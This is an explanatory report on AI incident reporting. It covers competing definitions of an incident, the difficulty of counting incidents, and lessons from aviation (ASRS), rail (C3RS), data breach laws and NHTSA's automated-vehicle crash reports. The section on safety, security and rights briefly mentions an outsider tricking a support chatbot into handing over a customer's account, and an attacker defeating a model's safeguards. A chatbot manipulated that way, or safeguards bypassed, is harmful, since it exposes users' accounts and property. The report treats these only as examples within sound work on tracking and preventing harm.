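# AI incident reporting: how voluntary and mandatory systems work, how they could be phased in, and what they show about harm from AI

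## What is an AI incident, and what is reporting for?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm or, in wider definitions, nearly did. A reporting system collects accounts of these events so that others can learn from them or hold someone responsible. Public collections of AI incidents began to appear around 2020, and the first legal duties to report incidents involving general-purpose AI followed in 2023.

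In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations brought severe financial burdens, and many children went into foster care. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the scandal as an incident with no clear beginning or end.

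### From flaw to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides an incident into stages that fit the Dutch case well. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. In the Dutch case, it was the discriminatory part of the algorithm, which existed before anyone ran it on a real family's file. Officials then used the algorithm on real claims, which brought the flaw into contact with the outside world. The paper calls this stage a situation. If the algorithm then marked an innocent family as suspect, but an official read the file, saw the mistake and closed the case, that would be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Where nobody caught the mistake and the authorities accused the family, the result was a harm event.

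Wei and Heim count near misses and harm events as incidents, and call the earlier conditions "issues" or "flaws". A near miss and a harm event have the same history until the file reaches the official's desk. In aviation, the difference between an accident and a serious incident likewise "lies only in the result", according to *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, an account of the international scheme by LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation.

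### Three definitions

Three bodies have shaped the general use of the term "AI incident". AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), describes the method the database still uses, in which editors group all the reports about one event under a numbered record. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member states, formed an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. Its definitions appeared in May 2024 in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024).

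| | Must harm have occurred? | Treatment of a near miss | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes | A hazard | Development, use or malfunction led to the harm, directly or indirectly |
| AI Incident Database | No | An incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | The harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system |
| AIAAIC | No | An incident, if it became public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | None in the definition itself |

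The OECD's broad list of harms covers health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, human and labour rights, intellectual property, other property, communities and the environment. Deliberate misuse counts, and harm during development can count too. Perset and Aranda give the example of a company that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material before it has deployed anything broadly.

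An allegation is enough for the AI Incident Database to record an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors that the database does not independently judge every factual claim, and that "implicated" does not mean solely responsible. AIAAIC differs in requiring that an incident become public. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition as an event that "becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm", which excludes a failure that a company keeps to itself. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a version of the definition without the clause on harm. Laws mostly define a narrower class of reportable event rather than the general term "AI incident".

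### A borderline case: cars that ran red lights

Paeth and colleagues give Incident 8 in the AI Incident Database, "Uber Autonomous Cars Running Red Lights", as an example of near harm, because the cars' behavior would have hurt someone in different surroundings. In the OECD's terms the same event is a hazard, because Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. If one of the cars had hit a pedestrian, the event would be an incident in both schemes, even though the software would have behaved the same way.

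The OECD may still record the event as a hazard. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports, has one category for incidents and another for hazards. But the numbers of "incidents" in the two collections are not directly comparable, because the collections count different things as incidents.

The AI Incident Database also distinguishes near misses by what prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor count it as near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. They usually don't count it when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. A case in which a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning fraudster counts, because the employee's action is an outside intervention. This rule keeps the database manageable,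 but a safety engineer might well want a record of the self-stopping robot too, since weekly shutdowns would be a warning sign.

Defining an incident as an event that caused actual harm can exclude most of what people report. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents resulted in no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. It is not known whether the proportion is similar for AI.

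### One incident or thousands?

Paeth and colleagues also use the Dutch scandal to show why incidents are hard to count, since it could be one incident or a separate incident for each family. Chatbots make counting harder. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot in a month and it gives dangerous advice to one in 10,000 of them. A thousand people then receive the advice, each in a private conversation, because of one flaw in one model. An editor could enter this as one incident or as a thousand.

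The definitions do not settle this question. The OECD's phrase "event, circumstance or series of events" allows either answer. Perset and Aranda say the phrase was included partly so that small incidents can together count as a serious one, but the definition has no rule for where a series ends. Sidhu and colleagues still list the question among the field's open problems.

Editors have had to improvise rules for what to record as an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discusses the use of facial recognition on Palestinians at Israeli checkpoints. The AI Incident Database had at least nine reports about the system but no known misidentification, so its editors had not entered it as an incident. If reports of every misidentification then arrived, creating a separate record for each would soon take up all the editors' time. They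 therefore introduced the "variant", a further event with the same system, the same causes and similar harms, which is listed under the first incident with a sub-number.

The current guide keeps variants and adds that a later lawsuit or recall belongs to the original incident. A coordinated disinformation campaign can be one record, and a single attack within it can have its own record if a detail such as a separate date or victim makes that useful for searching. These rules are sensible for a searchable collection, but they also mean that the database's total mixes units, since a campaign across several countries and a minor collision can each add one.

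Other projects separate incidents differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident and uses a language model to judge which records belong together. Records are kept separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed merge leaves a duplicate. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a four-day window. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that coverage of one event often continues for months or years, so a single incident can end up as several entries.

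*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, defines its counting unit and makes no claims about how common the failures are. It would help if records also gave the number of people harmed, separately from the number of events. For private conversations with a chatbot, however, perhaps only the company that runs it can estimate that number, and even the company may not be able to.

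### Safety, security and rights

Incidents also differ in kind. In a safety incident, an AI system harms people or things around it, as when an automated car hits a pedestrian. In a security incident, an outsider attacks or exploits the AI system, for instance by tricking a support chatbot into handing over a customer's account. In a rights incident, the use of an AI system violates someone's legal or human rights, as with the Dutch algorithm.

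One event can belong to more than one kind. For example, an attacker who defeats a model's safeguards may then use the model to cause property damage. The distinction still matters for how a report is handled. Wei and Heim note that details of a security weakness can help other attackers, whereas information about a safety hazard has to be shared for others to learn from it.

### Learning and accountability

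A reporting system can help the people who design, run and oversee a technology learn from past events and prevent new ones. It can also support accountability, which means that someone answers for harm through corrective action or a penalty.

People can learn from an incident report even when no one was at fault. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, gives an example in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026). While flying in California, Accascina clipped the corner of a restricted block of airspace because another radio call had drowned out the part of an instruction that distinguishes "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nothing came of it, but Accascina reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and which has no power to punish, because the same misunderstanding could recur in worse conditions.

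The Dutch families, by contrast, needed an official finding of who had wronged them, and redress. Accountability can also prevent harm by discouraging carelessness. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws that require firms to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. The study found that the laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms gave up some unsafe practices. Few systems pursue both purposes at once, because people who expect a fine have a reason not to report.

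The purpose of reporting affects whether it is voluntary or mandatory. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines mandatory reporting as a regulatory obligation on organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, the reporting system's operator encourages individuals and groups to report, but no law requires them to. CSET treats reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups as a separate category, "citizen reporting". The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both accept citizen reports.

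Laws that require incident reporting for general-purpose AI are recent. A Chinese regulation of August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to open a channel for users' complaints and to report illegal content to the government. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, which requires reporting of "serious incidents". As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found no other jurisdiction with such a mandate. California passed one later that year in SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which was finalized in 2026, uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident".

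### From event to lesson

Reporting is one step in a longer process, and an incident can be lost at any step. Someone first has to detect it. AI companies screen their models' inputs and outputs with automated classifiers, run slower checks on whatever these flag, and periodically review logs. These methods still miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. When a harm affects many users slightly, the company may see nothing unusual. Detection then depends on the affected people, who must first realise that an AI system played a part.

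Next, someone reports the incident to the company, a regulator or a public database. To establish the cause, an investigator then needs evidence from the time of the event of what the user asked, what the system did, who had changed its permissions, which safeguards were in place and who had approved the design. If the company did not keep these records, the inquiry may end without finding the cause.

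Programmers can patch many security holes in ordinary software, but Wei and Heim observe that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. Someone therefore has to check afterwards whether a fix worked. The last step is to share the lesson with others who run similar systems. NASA does this for pilots with a public bulletin called CALLBACK, but keeps the individual reports confidential.

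The later steps are the weakest in AI. Wei and Heim found that the field had no agreed way to classify incidents, investigate them or evaluate remedies, and that public databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents. CSET recommends an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents, much as investigative boards already do for transport accidents.

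## What has incident reporting achieved in aviation, medicine and other industries?

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

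NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this crash. Wei and Heim note that many people consider ASRS the gold standard of voluntary reporting, and that proposals for AI often use the aviation regulator's voluntary systems as a model.

### How ASRS works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage people from trusting the program. In August 1975 it therefore arranged for NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to receive and analyse the reports. NASA began operating the system in April 1976, with FAA funding.

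Anyone can file a report, on paper or online. Airline and air taxi pilots wrote 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026. Other civilian pilots wrote 1,418 and flight attendants wrote 1,302. Air traffic controllers and mechanics each wrote fewer than 300.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explain what happens to a report:

1. NASA stamps it with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
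2. If the report concerns a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it concerns an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on.
3. If the report describes a hazard that someone should deal with soon, the analysts send out an alert without identifying details.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
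5. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and address, known as the ID strip, and keeps no copy. The stamped strip is the reporter's proof of having filed.
6. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and combine reports about the same event. They put the most useful records in a public database and destroy the originals.

Reports to ASRS are confidential but not anonymous at first, so NASA can ask reporters questions before removing their names.

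The FAA promises not to use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It may still hear about the same event in another way, for instance from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. The FAA can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

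- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

The stamped strip works like an insurance policy for pilots, which gives them a selfish reason to report. This probably increases the number of reports but may also skew them, because a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake has more to gain from filing than one whose mistake nobody saw.

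NASA cannot correct the problems reported to it. It sends urgent ones to the responsible organisation as "alert bulletins" and less urgent ones as "For Your Information" notices, and discusses some with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. After a 2023 notice about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for an active taxiway. After another notice, about two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, an FAA office said it would have the charts corrected within months.

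In its early days ASRS received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it averaged 8,841 a month. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. The FAA's 2021 guidance states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

### Why the railroad version did not spread

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) started a similar program in 2007, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, or C3RS. Workers report events such as a train that fails to slow down for a temporary speed restriction. NASA, which took over the processing in 2010, removes the names and passes each report to a review team at the railroad. The team usually includes managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector, who look for the root cause and recommend a fix.

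GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit for Congress, found that only 23 of the nearly 800 US railroads had joined the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) by August 2022. They employed about 23% of the eligible workers and included none of the seven largest freight railroads. The C3RS database then held about 17,500 reports, fewer than the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received in an average quarter of 2022.

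Much of the difference arises because C3RS needs the employer's consent and ASRS doesn't. When a pilot reports to ASRS, the FAA gives up a penalty, and the airline doesn't have to agree to anything. A railroad worker can use C3RS only if the employer has signed an agreement with the FRA that gives up some of the employer's power to discipline staff. Of the 14 non-participating railroads GAO interviewed, six raised concerns about giving up this power, and three of those six said workers might report mistakes just to escape punishment.

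Ten of the 14 said they already had internal reporting systems. These can work faster than C3RS, because NASA protects workers' identities by waiting at least 30 days before it forwards a report. If a hazard is urgent, NASA phones the railroad within about five days. But FRA officials pointed out that lessons from internal systems do not reach other railroads. Internal reporting had the same limitation at the airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain in 1974. Union leaders also say that workers avoid company hotlines because they fear retribution (Fortune, 2024).

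Some railroads also worried about confidentiality. One small freight company told GAO that it had so few employees and incidents that people could easily guess who had filed a report. One large freight railroad was uneasy about having an FRA inspector on the review team, because the team's discussions might count against it in later safety inspections.

The railroads that did join also had difficulties. The definition of a "close call" was vague, so some review teams spent much of their time arguing about whether a worker qualified for protection instead of looking for causes. Some reports were too short to be useful, including one that read only "I was speeding." Even so, seven of the eight participating railroads that GAO interviewed said they had learned through C3RS about safety problems they would otherwise have missed.

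In early 2023 a Norfolk Southern train derailed in Ohio and released toxic gases. Soon afterwards the seven largest freight railroads all agreed to join C3RS, as Vantuono reported in the trade magazine *Railway Age*. They also wanted an exception for repeat violations, and their trade group argued that aviation allows discipline when a worker reports the same violation more than once in five years. Under the ASRS rule, however, a pilot loses protection because of an earlier FAA finding of a violation, not an earlier report.

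Two and a half years after the derailment, none of the seven railroads that had promised to join the program had fully done so, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. Norfolk Southern and BNSF had started partial trials. BNSF's trial ended in September 2025, when the company, the FRA and the train dispatchers' union could not agree on terms, according to the American Train Dispatchers Association's *C3RS pilot program to end at BNSF, but continue at NS* (2025).

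Railroads used to need a federal waiver to take part in the program, because the normal rules require them to revoke an engineer's certificate after certain mistakes. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) removed the need for a waiver but left the program voluntary. The waiver was probably not the main obstacle, since the FRA had never refused one. In August 2026 the FRA's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 participants, with Norfolk Southern still taking part only as a pilot.

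### What mandatory reporting changed

The best evidence on mandatory reporting comes from American data breach notification laws. All fifty states now have one, but they passed them at different times and with different requirements, so researchers can compare states with and without a given rule. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses synthetic control, a method that compares each state that adopts a rule with a weighted mix of states that have not. The method sets the weights so that the mix matches the adopting state's trend before the change.

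Kesari found that requiring companies to notify a state regulator, such as the attorney general, of a data breach reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Requiring companies to tell consumers had only a small effect, as did giving consumers a right to sue. This suggests that the effect of a report depends on what its recipient can do about it. A consumer who learns of a breach can change a password, whereas an attorney general can investigate the company.

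The laws' effects also depended on their details. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to Wei and Heim's account of the study. But laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches raised the rate of identity theft reports by 4%. Perhaps people who get many unimportant notices stop reading them, or perhaps the notices prompted more people to complain, in which case the harm itself may not have grown.

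The results of other studies are less clear. Romanosky's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft* found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 5.7% on average between 2002 and 2009. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. These results could all be correct, because a company that reports a breach quickly may limit the damage without preventing the breach. But they are evidence against the idea that the laws worked by making companies more careful beforehand. However, a reporting law also reveals breaches that companies would have kept quiet, so the number of known breaches is an imperfect measure of how many occur.

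US car safety regulation shows the risk of vague reporting rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road safety regulator, requires manufacturers to hand over documents related to safety defects, but it was once unclear which documents this covered. Wei and Heim cite a 2005 study which found that manufacturers responded by denying that defects existed, answering the regulator's questions in confusing or misleading language, and arguing that problems were not related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for exactly the issues the regulator had identified.

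Railroads have less room to dispute what their accident reporting rules mean. In 2022 a railroad had to report a collision or similar accident if the damage exceeded $11,300, and it had to report deaths immediately by telephone. A railroad can still underestimate the damage.

### How much gets reported

The reporting rate, or share of incidents that get recorded, varies widely between fields. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. In Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies, the median estimate was that 94% of drug side effects went unreported.

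One reason for the gap is that bird strikes are easier to recognise than the side effects of drugs. A bird strike often leaves a dent or remains on the aircraft, which make the cause clear. A side effect may look like a symptom of the patient's illness or something unrelated, so a doctor has to suspect the drug before they can report it.

Whether an event gets reported also depends on how many people could report it. A pilot, a mechanic, a controller and an airport worker may each come across evidence of the same bird strike. Most reports in the FAA's wildlife data came through one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had already submitted. By contrast, perhaps only the patient and one doctor know about a medicine's side effect, and the doctor may be too busy to fill in a form.

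*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare more generally has led to missing incidents and to data that researchers cannot compare. A system with a low reporting rate can still be useful, because even a few reports can point to an unexpected side effect, but its totals are hard to interpret. If the share of side effects that doctors report rises from 6% to 9%, the number of reports goes up by half even if patients have no more side effects than before.

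AI incidents fall at both ends of this range. A crash involving a driverless car leaves damage and witnesses, much as a bird strike does. Harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice is more like a side effect, because the user may never connect it with the advice.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

NASA credits the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with a part in several important changes. One is crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and work as a team. Another is the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA also says that the system that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft had its beginnings in ASRS.

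But ASRS was not the only source of these ideas, and much else changed over the same fifty years. Engines became more reliable, flight simulators improved, and airliners got alarms that warn of approaching ground, the danger that killed the people on Flight 514. NASA does not try to separate the effects, and its anniversary article calls the accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

Better evidence on the effect of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would be hard to get from the available data, because the system opened to the whole country at once and left no group of American pilots without it. Researchers studying data breach notification laws had a comparison group because states adopted the laws at different times.

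A simple before-and-after comparison of railroad accidents could be misleading. According to the GAO, train accidents caused by human error fell by nearly half, from 1,270 in 2005 to 656 in 2009, while accidents with other causes fell by 37%. C3RS can hardly explain the change, because it was a small pilot that existed for only part of that time. If a national reporting system had opened in 2005, it might well have received the credit. These are raw counts, so a fall in traffic could account for some of the drop.

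The number of reports does not show whether flying has become safer either. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic kept many aircraft on the ground. That 39% drop does not mean that flying became 39% safer per flight. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects voluntary reports from business aviation, considers its reports good for finding where risk is concentrated, but not yet good enough to measure how much the risk has changed.

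Reports have identified specific hazards, such as confusing markings and inconsistent charts, which the people responsible then fixed. Some of these fixes probably prevented accidents, though nobody knows how many did. The evidence is not strong enough to support the broader claim that reporting was a main cause of aviation's safety record.

### What the successful systems had in common, and what AI has

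The FAA got people to report by having NASA, which could not punish them, receive the reports. Bills in Congress have proposed or explored a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate the AI industry. None had become law by July 2025, when Wei and Heim surveyed the field. The public AI incident databases are also independent, but they cannot promise anyone immunity. Wei and Heim found that these databases lacked industry support and that most of the top contributors to one of them, the AI Incident Database, came from civil society.

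Immunity itself would be harder to arrange for AI engineers. The FAA could encourage pilots to report by promising not to suspend their licences, but AI engineers have no licence, so a regulator has few penalties to waive. An engineer who reports a problem is more likely to worry about being fired or sued. Only employers, or a law that binds them, can protect engineers from that, and C3RS shows how reluctant employers can be to volunteer. Unions helped to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

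People also reported more reliably when they could tell that a reportable event had occurred. AI has no agreed definition of an incident, and many of its harms are hard to see from a single conversation. However, the company running a chatbot may have a log of exactly what the chatbot told the user, while doctors rarely have such a complete record when they try to reconstruct a side effect.

Bird-strike reporting worked partly because it had many channels. AI will need several too, since the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the person who uses the product may each know a different part of what went wrong. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, most reports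 will go to the companies whose apps they use. When Wei and Heim looked, some model developers had no channel for such reports.

Finally, someone has to read the reports, understand them and get the lesson to people who can act on it. AI developers are in some ways well placed to act, because a change to one model can reach millions of users at once. But they compete closely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data, which others may need to learn from an incident. The range of harms also makes AI reports harder to understand. A former airline pilot at NASA can make sense of most of what other pilots write, whereas an analyst of AI incidents might have to assess both a financial scam and the deletion of a company's code.

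## What has mandatory reporting shown about AI in cars and medical devices?

American companies have had to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving since 2021, and injuries linked to medical devices for much longer. Some of those devices now use AI. These reports show what companies disclose about AI when the law requires it, and how much work it takes to learn anything from what they disclose.

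The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made reporting mandatory for cars through its Standing General Order, issued in June 2021. The order went to 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the list had 106 names. Car owners do not have to report.

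### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Some ADS vehicles carry a safety driver, especially during testing.

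Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash is reportable only if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to its end. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver just before impact. The reporting deadline is counted from when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it.

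The deadline depends on how serious the crash was, and NHTSA has changed the deadlines twice:

| Type of crash | From 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | One day, with an update on day 10 | One day, with an update on day 10 | Five days |
| An air bag deployed | One day | Five days | Five days |
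| A tow truck removed a vehicle | One day | Five days | Five days for ADS; no longer a trigger for Level 2 |
| Less serious ADS crashes | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the ADS vehicle struck something |

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency dropped the one-day deadline. Companies complained that it forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. Under the 2025 amendment, companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and two companies no longer both have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it.

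A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order has not changed since. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA answered 14 public comments and kept the rules as they were. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden. It also plans to turn the order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation.

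### What the reports contain

The number of crashes depends heavily on how researchers clean the data. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with 3,773 ADS reports covering crashes up to August 2026. Keeping only the latest version of each report left 3,336. Jang then dropped 83 cases in which the ADS was not confirmed to be on and 222 in parking lots, and merged reports about the same event, which left 2,668 crashes. After reading the narratives, Jang removed another 218, including some that were not collisions.

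Two other analyses cover July 2021 to June 2025. Wiacek (2026), in the NHTSA presentation *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counts 1,493 crashes. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) counts 1,477, partly because it leaves out crashes with missing information.

Most ADS crashes are minor. About one in ten of the 241 that Jang analysed involved at least a minor injury. In the first ten months of reporting, 108 of 130 ADS crashes injured nobody and one caused serious injuries, according to Traffic Technology Today. The order has never required reports of minor Level 2 crashes, so a higher share of serious crashes is to be expected in the Level 2 figures. For the same ten months, Automotive Fleet's *New NHTSA Data Shows ADAS Connected to Hundreds of Collisions* (2022) gives 392 Level 2 crashes, with six people killed and five seriously injured. The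 form records only the worst injury alleged in each crash, which makes it easier to count fatal crashes than people killed.

About two-thirds of the 2,450 crashes in Jang's final set happened in 2025 or 2026, even though the 2025 amendment exempted some minor ones. For planning purposes, NHTSA assumes 5,425 ADS crashes a year, about twice the number Jang found in five years, and 3,704 reports of Level 2 crashes.

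The reports are more informative about how ADS vehicles crash. Wiacek found that rear-end collisions were the most common type of crash among cars and other light vehicles, at 31%. In 97% of these, the other vehicle ran into the ADS vehicle. The ADS vehicle was standing still in about 60% of all crashes that happened with the ADS on.

Jang compared driverless vehicles with human drivers, using a federal sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. Crashes that involved no other vehicle and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers.

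This doesn't prove that the other driver was always at fault. A robotaxi that often brakes abruptly would get hit from behind more often. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless vehicles were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers, so they weren't unusually likely to be stopped when hit. This is somewhat reassuring, but we can tell little from it about how hard a vehicle braked just before the impact.

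The pattern may also change because the reporting rules changed. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report a crash with less than $1,000 of damage if another vehicle hit theirs and nothing more serious happened. The share of reported crashes in which the ADS vehicle was struck will probably fall, even if the vehicles drive as before.

### Why the totals cannot rank companies

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. A company with 100 crashes may be much safer than one with 10 if its vehicles drive a hundred times as far. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect mileage, but the agency replied that the order is meant to give early warning of defects and is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison. NHTSA can still request mileage once it has opened an investigation.

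The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, complained to NHTSA that data without mileage or vehicle counts are of limited use for analysis. The complaint is fair, but manufacturers hold that information, as NHTSA noted in 2022.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they know about. A robotaxi operator's cars carry many cameras and sensors, so it can hardly miss a crash. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some cannot send crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

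Two fatal crashes of Ford cars, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, show how large this gap can be. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise had contributed to both, as Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reported. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* adds that Ford had no way to learn about the crashes. A carmaker that can miss fatal crashes can presumably miss many less serious ones too. The board has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash.

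The public files may be missing some of the most useful information. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA withholds them while it considers the request. Without these fields, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a software update preceded a run of similar crashes.

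Even the fields that everyone fills in do not always mean the same thing. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver when nobody is operating the car, while Cruise, another robotaxi company, always entered a remote operator. Jang found that searching the 2021–2024 crashes for "None" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. A tow also doesn't always mean serious damage. A tow truck took away only the ADS vehicle in 791 crashes, and the other party's in 159. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

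*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists vehicle crash filings among the few sources that directly show the amount of harm. That is fair for a count of ADS crashes once duplicates are removed, but it overstates what the filings show about Level 2 cars, because nobody knows how many crashes the manufacturers never heard about.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

A few robotaxi companies publish their mileage, which makes a proper comparison with human drivers possible. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), combined the federal reports on Waymo with state records of police-reported crashes by human drivers. It covered San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between July 2021 and December 2024.

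Since companies must report even trivial ADS crashes, the researchers counted only those that a human driver would have been expected to report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The results varied by city, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample.

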